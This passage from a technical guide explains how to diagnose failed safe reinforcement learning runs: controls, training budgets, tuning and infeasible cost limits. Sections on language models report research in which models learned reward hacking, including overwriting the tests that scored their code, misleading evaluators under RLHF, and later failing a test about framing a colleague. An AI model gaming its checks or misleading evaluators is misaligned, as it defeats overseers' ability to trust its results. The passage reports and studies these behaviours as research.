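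Always taking the most probable action can also give a higher cost than sampling from the policy. Take the earlier example of a fast route with a cost of 50 and a slow one with no cost, but with a limit of 30. A policy that takes the fast route 60% of the time has an average cost of 30 and meets the limit, but always taking the more probable route gives a cost of 50. Training constrained the sampled policy, because the multiplier was adjusted according to that policy's cost.

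Training and evaluation costs can also differ when the checkpoint loads correctly, if training uses sampled actions and evaluation uses deterministic ones. To check for this, the researcher can evaluate the checkpoint both ways, with perhaps 200 episodes each. If it passes with sampled actions and fails with deterministic ones, the researcher should report both results and say which kind of action the robot will use.

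### Controls

Hand tests catch only the faults the researcher thought to look for. Controls can catch others because they run all or a large part of the program on a case with a known answer. A positive control uses a case known to pass, and a negative control uses one known to fail.

The simplest positive control is a robot scripted to stay where it starts, on a task where starting positions are free of hazards. Its cost should be zero. If the measured cost is not zero, the evaluation is counting something other than the robot's contact with hazards. A matching negative control is a robot scripted to park in a hazard, and its cost should be 1 on every step.

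These scripts take minutes to run and can rule out gross errors in how the evaluation counts costs. They don't test training or checkpoint loading, because a script has no network or normalisation statistics. Standing still isn't harmless in every environment, because a walking robot may fall over.

Ordinary PPO can serve as an unconstrained control. It ignores cost, so it should exceed the cost limit. If it does, the metric can detect an unsafe policy, and optimizing reward alone isn't enough to meet the limit. This control doesn't test the multiplier or its connection to the policy, because ordinary PPO has no multiplier.

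If ordinary PPO passes a task, a safe method passing it too is no evidence that the method's safety mechanism works. Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO passed the easiest level of two CRAX tasks. On Height, a humanoid robot has to move forward under a low ceiling, and on Pathway, a two-legged walker has to step around hazards. PPO's final cost was 20.2 on Height and 15.0 on Pathway, both under the limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian also passed on Pathway, with a slightly higher cost of 16.6, but a program with its multiplier disconnected would have passed both tasks too.

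Whether a task works as a negative control depends on its difficulty and on the learner. PPO's cost on Height rose to 52.1 at the second level, but on Pathway it stayed under the limit until the third level, where it reached 36.7. On the easiest level of Height, unconstrained soft actor-critic exceeded the limit, but PPO didn't.

The Height task also shows that a method can meet the cost limit and still perform unexpectedly. If cost never exceeds the limit, a multiplier that starts at zero should stay there, and PPO-Lagrangian should perform like PPO. Yet it earned a reward of 2,793 against PPO's 5,230. Variation between seeds may explain some of this. The per-step limit is another possible cause. An episode that ends in a fall after 200 steps with a total cost of 10 is well under the episode limit of 25, but its cost per step is 0.05, twice the limit of 0.025. The multiplier could then rise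 even on a task where no agent breaks the episode limit.

Comparing a safe method with the unconstrained learner can also help reveal that the method has lost its cost signal, but a match doesn't prove there is a bug. On the Goal task, Sauté RL's version of PPO had a cost of 94.0, close to plain PPO's 100.4, even though the cost signal was reaching it. In a separate three-seed sweep, raising the discount on its cost allowance from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered its cost from 93.6 to 0.2. Reward also fell, from 34.6 to −0.6, so neither setting gave a useful agent, but the failure at 0.99 came from the discount setting rather than a broken connection.

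The researcher can also run an established method through the same code on a task where others have reported that it passes. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives results for many methods after 10 million steps under a cost limit of 25. The table shows mean episode cost and its standard deviation on four tasks.

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | 958.1 ± 134.5 | 12.1 ± 6.6 |
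| Car Goal 1 | 58.1 ± 42.1 | 21.7 ± 32.1 |
| Point Goal 1 | 55.7 ± 35.6 | 25.8 ± 35.0 |
| Car Button 1 | 374.0 ± 156.6 | 55.5 ± 89.6 |

Ant Velocity, in which a four-legged robot has to keep under a speed limit, is the best control of the four. PPO fails by a huge margin, and PPO-Lagrangian passes by about two standard deviations. On Car Button 1, the published PPO-Lagrangian agents failed, so a faithful copy should also fail. Point Goal 1 is closest to the example run's task, but its published results vary widely around a mean almost exactly at the limit, so a single run could easily pass or fail.

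The control also needs to run for the published training budget. In the comparison by Tomilin and colleagues, costs on Ant Velocity were still around 25 after 2 million steps, so a control stopped then could fail even if the code were correct.

The researcher's implementation doesn't need to match the published reward exactly. OmniSafe compared its own PPO with those in two widely used libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. On Ant Velocity, OmniSafe's version earned an average reward of 4,296, compared with 2,607 for Tianshou's and 1,781 for Stable-Baselines3's, but on a similar task with a two-legged runner, OmniSafe's had the lowest reward. The researcher can expect about as much agreement as a pass on cost and a reward of the right order of magnitude.

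Passing this control makes a serious fault in the shared training and evaluation code much less likely. The control doesn't test code specific to the new task, such as its cost function, or parts of a new method that the established one lacks. It can also miss a fault that weakens the penalty only slightly, especially on a task with a wide margin.

For the last control, the researcher turns off updates to the multiplier λ and fixes it at a very large value, such as 100. Reward then hardly affects the policy update, so cost should fall close to zero, probably along with most of the reward. If cost does fall, the cost signal is reaching the policy update with the right sign.

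The multiplier has to be very large for the result to be clear. Tomilin and colleagues varied a comparable penalty in the Sauté version of PPO. On the Goal task, raising it from 1 to 5 reduced cost only from 93.6 to 92.8. At 20, cost fell to 12.2 and reward to −11.2. Someone who stopped at 5 might have concluded that the penalty was not being applied.

If cost stays high even at 100, the connection may be broken, the sign may be wrong, or clipping may be capping the penalty. The penalty may also be so large that it destabilizes learning, so it is worth trying a few values. A pass doesn't show that the multiplier update works, because the update is switched off during the test. The code with the discounting fault, for example, would pass easily. A pass also doesn't show that an agent can meet the limit while still doing its task.

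### Two recent cases

Both of these cases come from language-model training, but their faults would be just as easy to mistake for findings in safe reinforcement learning.

*CoTrace* (2026) describes training a language model to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. An automatic checker gave a reward only if the model completed the task and submitted its work. At first, the model never submitted anything, so every attempt scored zero. The learning algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and favours the better ones, and with identical scores it had nothing to learn from. The obvious explanation was that the model wasn't capable enough.

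The team first suspected the length limit, which was cutting off 88% of the model's responses. They raised it until no responses were cut off, but the model still submitted nothing. The cause was the prompt, which lacked instructions for submitting. The environment's instructions were lost at every reset, and another setting overwrote the only other message that mentioned submitting.

After the team rebuilt the prompt and corrected the working directory, rewards began to appear. In a later series of training rounds, the system learned to solve 12 more of the 102 tasks, 7 of them through reinforcement learning. More seeds or longer training wouldn't have revealed the fault. The best clue was that the submission rate was exactly zero in every run, since a merely weak model would usually submit something, even if it was wrong.

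The second case concerns a positive result. A 2025 study reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers people rate highly, can teach models to mislead human evaluators. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) reviewed the study's code. In one experiment, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. When the reviewers reran the original code, the reward again rose during training while accuracy fell slightly.

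The reviewers also noticed that each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. This led them to two problems. The code cut each story to a few hundred words, which left too little information to answer 86 to 88% of the questions, according to another language model that the reviewers used as a judge. The reward model, which scored the answers, wasn't given the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded convincing.

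The reviewers then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original study. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they cut the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the misleading pattern of reward rising as accuracy fell didn't return.

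The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it isn't enough by itself to produce the misleading pattern. The reviewers go too far when they attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text, since the newer model or the added reasoning also made a difference. The reviewers reran only one of the study's experiments and did not repeat its tests with human evaluators. They also accept the general claim that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

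The original researchers replied that the limited information was intentional, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. ICLR Blogposts counters that those judges had other aids and that the paper never mentioned the restriction. Without a written specification, it is hard to tell whether the restriction was a bug or a design choice.

The reviewers became suspicious because the models behaved oddly, even though the reward and accuracy curves looked like those in the original paper. The equivalent check for the example run would be to watch the robot in a few episodes from checkpoint 10. A robot that slowly clips the edges of hazards on its way to a goal may only need more training or a larger penalty, but one that drives straight through them may not be receiving the cost signal at all.

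## Insufficient training budget

A budget failure is a failed run that would have passed with more training steps and the same code and settings. Data from the failed run can make this explanation more or less likely, but only a longer run can confirm it.

Tomilin and colleagues may have recorded a negative result caused by too little training on CRAX's Reach task, in which a robot arm moves to a target while avoiding hazards. They trained P3O, a method that raises its cost penalty by 10% at a time while cost is over the limit, for 300 million steps with three seeds. The average cost was 32.2, over the limit of 25. With 500 million steps and the same settings otherwise, the average cost was 25.4 in another three runs and 24.6 in a set of ten. The extra training probably helped, but chance may also have played a part, because results on this task vary a lot between seeds. The two sets of longer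 runs earned average rewards of 31.4 and 98.6.

### Why a cost limit lengthens training

An agent that ignores cost pursues the same objective throughout training, but with PPO-Lagrangian the objective changes whenever the multiplier does, so the agent has to keep adjusting. The agent also can't learn to avoid hazards until it has run into some. Tomilin and colleagues give this as the reason all four methods they followed through training clearly exceeded the limit on the Push and Circle tasks.

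The multiplier needs time as well. It has to climb from zero to its working value, at which cost settles at the limit. A researcher can calculate the shortest possible climb before training:

minimum number of updates = working value / (η × largest excess over the limit)

In the example run, cost starts near 58, so the multiplier can rise by at most about 0.033 per update. If its working value is 2.5, reaching it takes at least 76 of the 100 updates. If the working value is 5, reaching it takes at least 152, so the run is too short. The actual rise takes longer than these minimums because the multiplier grows more slowly as cost falls.

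Cost can therefore exceed the limit for much of a run that ends within it. On CRAX's Humanoid Velocity task, a two-legged robot has to walk forward without breaking a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues followed four methods on this task. Three exceeded the cost limit during training but met it by the end, with final costs of 12.0 for PPO-Lagrangian, 14.3 for its PID variant and 19.3 for P3O. The fourth, FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can move the policy, stayed within the limit. It ended with a cost of only 3.1 but had barely learned to walk, with a reward of 228 against PPO-Lagrangian's 2,443.

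Tomilin and colleagues also averaged the excess over the whole of training and divided it by the limit. This ratio was above 1 for P3O on this task and is 0.68 for the example run, so violations as large as the example run's don't rule out a safe final policy. More steps don't guarantee one either, since two other methods trained for the same 500 million steps on Humanoid Velocity and finished over the limit. CRPO, which switches between raising reward and lowering cost, ended at 29.0, and the Sauté version of PPO ended at 480.5.

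Learning the task first and safety afterwards doesn't reliably save time. On the hardest level of Reach, Tomilin and colleagues trained ordinary PPO for half the steps, then used the other half to train a safe method starting from the PPO policy. Every method except FOCOPS ended above the cost limit. The researchers suggest that policies trained without a constraint have trouble adapting to one, but half the usual number of steps may have been too few. When PPO-Lagrangian was trained for all 500 million steps, it met the limit on that level with a cost of 23.1.

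### Reading the example run's curve

In the example run, a straight line fitted to all ten checkpoints falls by 3.05 units of cost per checkpoint, with a standard error of 0.49 from evaluation noise, so cost clearly fell over the run as a whole. A line fitted to the last four checkpoints falls by 1.4 per checkpoint, with a standard error of 2.0. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 5.3 per checkpoint to a rise of 2.5, which includes both the full-run rate of 3.05 and no change.

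It isn't even clear that the decline slowed down. The decline was 4.1 per checkpoint over the first six checkpoints, with a standard error of 1.1. That is 2.7 more than over the last four, but the standard error of the difference is 2.3.

Extrapolating the cost trend therefore doesn't help much. If cost fell by 3.05 per checkpoint, it would drop from 31 to the limit in another 400,000 steps. At 1.4 per checkpoint, it would take about 860,000 steps, and if the curve is already flat, cost will never reach the limit.

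The training log probably contains a better estimate of the trend, because the last 40 updates used 800 training episodes, ten times as many as the last four evaluations. The slope of a line fitted to those 40 averages would have a standard error of about 0.6 per ten updates, small enough to distinguish a fall of 1.4 from zero. This error includes only the noise between episodes, and real fluctuations in the policy would increase it.

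The multiplier is more useful for estimating how much longer the run needed to be. Suppose it is at 1.7, by the calculation given earlier, and has to reach 2.5. An excess of 6 adds 0.006 per update, so the remaining 0.8 takes at least 130 more updates, or 2.6 million steps, which is longer than the whole run. The multiplier climbs more slowly as cost approaches the limit, because the excess shrinks. If the excess stays proportional to the multiplier's remaining climb, cost will still be about 27 after those 130 updates. Getting within 1 of the limit will take about 240 updates, or 4.8 million steps.

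The working value of 2.5 is only an assumption. Between checkpoints 5 and 10, cost fell by 10 while the multiplier rose by 0.47, and at that rate a multiplier of 2.0 would be enough. An even lower value might work, because the policy takes time to adjust to each increase and may not have finished adjusting to 1.7. The researcher can test this by freezing the multiplier at 1.7 and training for a few dozen more updates. If cost keeps falling, the policy was still adjusting.

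These calculations can be misleading if the code caps the multiplier. Tomilin and colleagues cap it at 2 in their Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic. If the example run had the same cap and the task needed a multiplier of 2.5, the run would fail however long it continued.

Many PPO implementations also reduce the policy's learning rate toward zero over the planned run. The training curve then flattens at the end because the policy has almost stopped changing, even if it could have learned more. Tomilin and colleagues keep the learning rate constant, which avoids this problem.

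### Budgets from other implementations

Copying the number of steps from a published experiment is risky, even for the same method. The studies already discussed trained PPO-Lagrangian for between 2 million and 500 million steps. Tomilin and colleagues say they made several CRAX tasks harder than the originals because their fast simulator allows much longer training. A training budget chosen for one benchmark therefore may not suit a task of the same name in another.

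Closely matched tasks can need different training budgets. In the Ant Velocity comparison described earlier, 1.0 million steps were enough for reward to level off in CRAX, but training on the Safety-Gymnasium version would have ended about halfway to its plateau with the same budget.

At the start of training, the reward was about −10 in CRAX and −175 in Safety-Gymnasium. CRAX limits the size of every action, while Safety-Gymnasium lets the untrained policy request very large movements and penalises it for them. The gap closed during training, so the early part of a reward curve can depend on details that don't affect the final policy.

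A researcher can measure this difference with the positive control from the previous section, PPO-Lagrangian on Ant Velocity, which shows how quickly their own code learns. If that run levels off at 3 million steps, the budgets published for either of those implementations are probably too small for the researcher's code.

### Telling a slow method from one with a low ceiling

Two methods can both score badly after a short run for different reasons. One may be slow but eventually good, and the other may already be near the best it will ever do. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate the two by fitting a curve to each method's progress. They trained language models on maths problems and measured R, the share of attempts that gave the right answer, as a function of the compute used, C:

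R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the score the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A method that learns slowly has a large C_mid or a small B, while one that levels off at a poor score has a low A.

In an invented example, two methods start at 0.20, with B equal to 2. The fast one has a ceiling of 0.50 and a midpoint of 1,000 hours of computing. The slow one has a ceiling of 0.65 and a midpoint of 4,000 hours.

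| Hours of computing | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 16,000 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

A comparison that stopped at 2,000 hours would have rejected the better method. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, training on small batches of problems looked better at first but had a lower performance ceiling than training on large ones. Increasing the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) slowed the model's early progress but raised its ceiling.

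They also tested the curve's predictions by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000. In three repeats of a shorter run, the estimated ceiling varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise. But the predictions were reliable only for stable training setups, and they left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours when fitting because early progress often didn't match the later curve.

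The predicted final score depends heavily on the formula used. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual formula for the first stage of language-model training, to the long run's data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, and it predicted an eventual score of 1.0. When they started the fit at 5,000 hours, it predicted 0.74. The actual scores levelled off near 0.65, and the curve given above predicted 0.645 from either starting point.

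Even the right formula can fail on short runs, because data from before a curve bends contain little information about where it will level off. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used the same formula and found that its runs were not enough to determine the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, far beyond what most researchers can afford. Both studies use a simpler formula for shorter runs, in which the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute.

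*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that such predictions were highly reliable for up to twice the compute on maths problems, but less reliable on coding and planning. The simpler formula has no ceiling, so if extended far enough, it predicts that any improving method will eventually pass. It therefore can't distinguish a slow method from a poor one.

The example run has the same problem. Here k is the checkpoint number, and the two curves decline toward different final costs:

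cost = 57 × 0.932ᵏ⁻¹

cost = 30 + 31 × 0.77ᵏ⁻¹

Both curves miss the ten measured costs by about 1.5 on average, well within the evaluation's standard error of 4.5. On the first curve, cost reaches the limit after about 2.5 million steps, and the multiplier would then hold it near 25. On the second, cost never gets below 30. The example run is a budget failure only if the first curve is right, and the measured costs don't favour either curve. Evaluating a checkpoint at 4 million steps on 200 episodes would usually show which is right.

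There is also less reason to expect a smooth curve here than in the maths experiments, because those models had a fixed objective, while PPO-Lagrangian's objective changes as the multiplier grows.

### A search for reward hacking that ran out of compute

Some negative results come from failing to produce unsafe behaviour. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to make language models learn reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem had a flawed checker, which gave the model its reward, and a secure one. The group measured hacking as the difference between the two scores.

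The group trained two Qwen 3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models hardly learned to hack unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In the example training run the group published, the hacking measure rose about a fifth as fast as the reward. Part of that rise wasn't hacking, because the flawed checkers also passed some honest but buggy solutions. The group varied the settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts per problem, but could not get high rates of hacking "for any training run we could feasibly study".

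That wording limits the claim to the amount of training the group could run. A measure that is still rising slowly at the end of a run could mean that the training budget was too small, but EleutherAI suspected that the models were the problem. In a separate experiment, the group trained models directly on examples of exploits and tested them on new kinds. When prompted for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that prompting, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The group decided to continue with GPT-OSS.

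In later open experiments, models did learn to hack through reinforcement learning, including a smaller Qwen model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes two environments that induced hacking in Qwen3-4B. In one, the model could overwrite the tests that scored its code. So being small or belonging to the Qwen 3 family doesn't prevent a model from learning to hack, though one obvious loophole may be much easier to learn than 26 different ones. Yudelson and Ivanov found that GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 reliably learned to hack across a varied set of coding environments, and that the hacking carried over to new ones.

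Whether the models learned to hack also depended on what they knew beforehand. Golechha, Black and Bloom trained two GPT-OSS models and two from the fully open Olmo 3 family in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. All four learned to hack when the prompt described the exploits, even though it also said not to use them. When the models had only read about the exploits in invented documents, both Olmo models still learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did, with two seeds each. Consistent hacking also required harder coding problems, and the models trained on documents needed settings that encouraged more exploration.

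The success of these experiments shows that EleutherAI's result was specific to its setup, and that small open models can learn to hack under other conditions. It doesn't show that more training steps alone would have been enough, because the experiments changed the models, the problems or the settings instead of only extending EleutherAI's runs.

### When "train longer" becomes an excuse

No experiment can refute the claim that a method would eventually pass, because a supporter could always ask for more training steps. To be testable, the claim needs a step limit, such as "this setup passes within 7 million steps". A failure also counts as a budget failure only if someone could feasibly run the extra training. If a method needs a thousand times more training than its users can run, it doesn't help them that it would eventually pass.

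Khatri and colleagues give a good example of such a test. For several of their settings, they fitted the curve at half the intended budget, predicted the score at the full budget, and then continued training to check the prediction.

The researcher in the example can do something similar by writing down a plan before continuing the run:

- Train for another 5 million steps, because the multiplier calculation gave 4.8 million.
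- Judge only the final checkpoint, on 200 new episodes.
- If the 95% interval for its mean cost is entirely above 25, reject the budget explanation for any length up to 7 million steps.

The plan should also include a prediction. If the working value is 2.5, the multiplier should end near 2.4 and the cost near 26. If the cost instead stays at 31, the multiplier will climb to about 3.2. The run would then have failed even with a penalty well above the supposed working value, and the researcher should look for another cause.

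An extended run has more checkpoints that could pass by luck, so the researcher also shouldn't stop as soon as one evaluation falls below 25.

To continue a run properly, the program has to restore the policy's weights, the multiplier, the optimizer's internal state, and the running statistics that normalise the observations. If the multiplier restarts at zero, the penalty disappears and the multiplier has to climb again. If the original program reduced its learning rate to zero, continuing from checkpoint 10 isn't equivalent to a run planned for 7 million steps, and the researcher should start a new run.

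A continued run that passes shows that this seed needed more time. To show that the setup usually passes at 7 million steps, the researcher has to train new seeds for that long. When comparing with another method, the researcher should extend training equally for both, since the other method might have improved too.

### How longer training can make safety worse

An agent can meet a safety limit early in training because it isn't yet skilled enough to be dangerous. For example, a humanoid robot that can't walk won't break a speed limit. On Humanoid Velocity, ordinary PPO learned to walk well and reached a cost of 1,153. FOCOPS met the cost limit on the same task but earned very little reward, so its low cost isn't good evidence that it would stay safe if it learned the task.

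Too little training can also hide the effects of loopholes. In the experiments by Golechha and colleagues, a model trained for too few steps to discover the exploits would have looked harmless. After the Olmo models learned to hack from documents, they did significantly worse on a test of whether they would frame a colleague than models trained with the loopholes closed. One of the hacking models failed 65% of the time. Hacking isn't always permanent, though. In one Olmo run where the prompt described the exploits, the model learned to hack and later stopped.

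Training can also break down after a promising start. Khatri and colleagues report that many of the methods they compared stopped improving early or got worse with more compute. Their baseline became unstable after about 3,500 hours because more than 10% of its answers reached the length limit. Verma describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so a rising training reward does not guarantee that a longer run is helping.

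In safe reinforcement learning, cost may also swing back over the limit after the multiplier starts to fall. If the example run's extension went as predicted, it would add about 140,000 units of cost to the 84,000 already incurred. That doesn't matter in a simulator, but on a real robot the extra training would cause more unsafe events than the entire original run.

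## Method failure, poor tuning and limits that cannot be met

Suppose the researcher checks the code, extends the example run to 7 million steps, and still finds a mean cost above 25. The settings may be wrong, the limit may be too strict for any policy to meet, or PPO-Lagrangian may not work on this task. Blaming the method makes sense only after ruling out bad settings and an impossible limit.

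### Defining method failure

Whether a method fails depends on the task, the cost limit and the amount of tuning. Nobody can test the claim that PPO-Lagrangian doesn't work, because the method has dozens of hyperparameters and a supporter can always propose other values. A testable claim would be that it exceeds a cost of 25 on a specified task, after 7 million steps, with each of 20 hyperparameter configurations drawn at random from stated ranges.

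A researcher can calculate how much the amount of tuning limits the claim. If a share f of the settings in the search ranges would pass, the chance that n random settings all fail is (1 − f)ⁿ. After 20 failures, the 95% upper limit on f is 14%. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 5% of settings pass takes 59 failures. If a good setting passes on only 80% of seeds and each setting gets one run, the upper limit on the share of good settings after 20 failures rises to about 17%.

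A single setting that meets the limit is enough to show that the tuning failed rather than the method, provided that setting also passes on new seeds. If all 20 settings had a true average cost of 31, with the spread of 6.7 between single runs assumed earlier, there would still be a 98% chance that at least one of the 20 runs had a cost of 25 or less.

### Whether any policy can meet the limit

A limit is feasible if at least one policy meets it, so a hundred failing policies don't prove that it is infeasible.

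The quickest way to test whether the limit can be met is to run a scripted policy. A stationary robot, like the earlier positive control, shows that the limit is feasible but does nothing useful. A better script drives to each goal around the hazards, and the researcher records both its reward and its cost. Such a script usually reads hazard positions directly from the simulator, so an agent with limited sensors might still be unable to learn a safe and useful policy, even though the script shows that the task allows one.

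Proving that a limit is infeasible requires a lower bound on the cost of every policy. Suppose the robot starts inside a hazard in 40% of episodes and needs at least 50 steps to drive out at full speed. Every policy then has an average cost of at least 20 per episode, so no method can meet a limit of 10. With the example run's learning rate, the multiplier would rise by at least 0.01 at every update, while cost levelled off near 20 and reward fell. If the penalty never affects the policy, cost is also flat and the multiplier also rises, but reward stays high.

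A policy can meet its cost limit without doing the task. On the hardest level of CRAX's Lift task, a six-legged robot has to walk forward while keeping four of its feet off the floor. Tomilin and colleagues report that five safe methods had costs between 1.1 and 1.6, well under the limit of 25, but none earned a reward above 0.1. Ordinary PPO earned a reward of 15.6 at a cost of 135.9. The task gives a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, so the robots trained with safe methods may have fallen almost at once, ending the episode before cost built up. Nobody has shown that a robot can walk within this limit, so the low reward isn't evidence against any of the five methods.

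By contrast, on the easiest level of the Goal task, a safe method called CRPO reached 31 goals while going around most hazards in an episode that Tomilin and colleagues plotted. Ordinary PPO reached 33 by cutting through them. A method that earns no reward on this level has missed a useful policy that another method found.

### Sweeping fixed multipliers

A more informative test is to train several policies, each with a different fixed multiplier, and plot their return against their cost. The upper edge of these points, where no policy has both a higher return and a lower cost than another, is the Pareto frontier. The multiplier doesn't have to climb in these runs, so if they all fail, its update rule isn't the cause.

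Spoor and colleagues ran the largest such sweep in a study first released in 2025 and revised in 2026. They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four navigation and four Velocity. On each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds per multiplier and 35 million steps per run. They then picked the best fixed multiplier for each of two cost limits per task. For each limit, they trained ten new seeds with that multiplier, ten with the plain update (which they call gradient ascent) and ten with the PID update. The study took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 core-hours. All its results are averages over the last 5% of training.

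The slope of a frontier gives the return an agent gains from one more unit of allowed cost. Where the slope is steep, tightening the limit greatly reduces return. On the Goal task, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 cut the plain update's return from 22.8 to 6.6. On Circle, where the robot has to circle a point without leaving a boundary, the same change had almost no effect (41.8 and 42.4). On Button, the plain update met the limit of 10 with a return of only 0.5, so a test that found no reward there at that limit would mostly reflect the limit rather than the method.

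A frontier shows the best results one learning algorithm found, and better results may be possible. When Spoor and colleagues repeated the sweep on Circle with soft actor-critic and five seeds, they got a worse frontier than with PPO.

Mixing policies may improve results even with the same learner. Picking one of two trained policies at random for each episode gives an average return and cost on the straight line between their two points. For a one-legged hopping robot, the frontier of return against cost rises steeply up to a cost of about 25, flattens until about 300, and then steepens again. If that shape isn't just noise, mixing a policy near 25 with one well above 300 would give a higher return than the policies in between at the same average cost.

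For the example run, the researcher could train at fixed multipliers of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. If the run at 4 ended with a cost of 20 and a good reward, PPO would be able to learn a policy that meets the limit. The original run would then have failed because its multiplier rose too slowly. If cost stayed above the limit of 25 even at a multiplier of 8, even though a scripted robot can meet it, the researcher would check PPO's own settings and, as with the large-multiplier control, the code.

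### Two readings of the PID result

On the Goal task with a limit of 10, Spoor and colleagues found that the PID update averaged a cost of 27.5 and the plain update 9.1. The standard deviation across the ten PID runs was only 2.1, so seed variation can't explain why the PID average exceeded the limit. On Circle, both updates met both limits. The table lists the four navigation tasks in order of the fixed multiplier that suited each limit.

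| Task | Cost limit | Chosen fixed multiplier | Cost, plain update | Cost, PID update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 25 | 0.73 | 25.4 | 20.4 |
| Circle | 25 | 0.80 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Circle | 10 | 1.07 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| Push | 10 | 2.24 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| Goal | 25 | 2.31 | 25.5 | 30.8 |
| Button | 25 | 4.33 | 26.7 | 24.9 |
| Goal | 10 | 4.67 | 9.1 | 27.5 |
| Button | 10 | 7.95 | 7.8 | 15.6 |

This could reasonably be called a method failure. Spoor and colleagues describe their PID gains as the most common choice in practice, and they didn't tune the plain update for each task either. Across all eight tasks, the PID update exceeded 7 of the 16 limits and the plain update exceeded 4. A user who kept the usual settings for both methods would do better with the plain update.

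Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of PID gains, as they acknowledge, and those gains made the multiplier change very slowly. Both K_P and K_I were 0.0001 and K_D was zero, while the plain update's learning rate was 0.035, or 350 times K_I. Both multipliers started at 1. On Goal with a limit of 10, the multiplier had to reach about 4.7. If the cost stayed at 27.5, the plain update would get there in about six updates. The PID update would raise the multiplier by about 3.1 over the entire run of 1,750 updates, to about 4.1.

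The table mostly fits this explanation. The PID update met the limit in the three cases where the multiplier could stay near its starting value, and missed it in four of the five where the multiplier had to at least double. Slowness may not fully explain the misses, though. A multiplier of 4 should have brought cost well below 27.5 by the end, if the policy had responded as it did in the fixed-multiplier runs. Perhaps a robot is slow to change its behavior after spending millions of steps learning to drive through hazards under a weak penalty.

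A stronger argument for poor tuning is that the PID rule contains the plain update as a special case. The plain update met the limit of 10 on Goal, so a PID update with K_I at 0.035 and the other gains at zero should meet it too.

Results from other groups also suggest that the gains are the problem. Tomilin and colleagues found that their PID version met the limit on all eight of CRAX's easiest tasks. When they lowered K_P from 10 to 1 on their Goal task, the cost rose from 25.1 to 28.3. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, trained a PID version for 10 million steps on Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task under a limit of 25. It had a cost of 25.1 and a return of only 6.4, compared with a cost of 30.8 and a return of 24.7 in the experiment by Spoor and colleagues. The method was therefore too cautious in *CSPO* and too lax in the Spoor experiment, whereas a basic flaw in the method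 would more likely have shown up the same way in both.

The PID result is therefore a tuning failure, though needing careful tuning is also a weakness of the method. Under the limit of 10, the PID update's return of 22.3 was about what the plain update earned under a limit of 25, so it had learned a reasonable policy for a looser limit than the one it was given.

### Settings outside the safety mechanism

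The ordinary PPO settings can matter more for a safe method than the multiplier, which a researcher will naturally tune first. One of these settings, the clip ε, controls how far a single update can move the policy. Once an action's probability has risen or fallen by a fraction ε, changing it further in the same direction does not improve PPO's objective.

Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings one at a time, with three seeds and 300 million steps per run. The table shows the results on the easiest Push task when they lowered the clip from their default of 0.3 to 0.1.

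| Method | Reward at 0.3 | Cost at 0.3 | Reward at 0.1 | Cost at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 24.6 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPO with PID | 31.4 | 25.2 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 25.3 | 82.1 | 25.9 |

FOCOPS, which doesn't use the clip, earned 50.3. It looks far better than the other three methods when they use the default clip, and far worse when they use 0.1. Three seeds are few, but such a large jump in all three methods is unlikely to be chance. The default settings came from a library tuned for walking robots with no safety constraint.

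Ordinary PPO earned 64.5 on this task with the default clip and longer training. PPO-Lagrangian earned more than that with the smaller clip while staying within the limit. Much of the reward that PPO-Lagrangian appeared to give up for safety was therefore lost because of the default clip.

FOCOPS also improved with tuning. In another sweep, with 500 million steps, its reward rose from 52.8 to 71.2 when Tomilin and colleagues weakened the term that keeps each new policy close to the old one. If a researcher tunes only one of two methods, the choice of which to tune can therefore determine which performs better.

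Cost was much less sensitive than reward. For PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and FOCOPS, cost stayed close to 25 in most configurations. This may only hold for runs long enough for the multiplier to settle, and the example run was too short for that.

P3O on the Reach task was an exception because its failure had two possible remedies. Longer training reduced its cost from 32.2 to about the limit, and a clip of 0.2 or 0.1 reduced it to about 22. The failure therefore counts as both a budget failure and a tuning failure.

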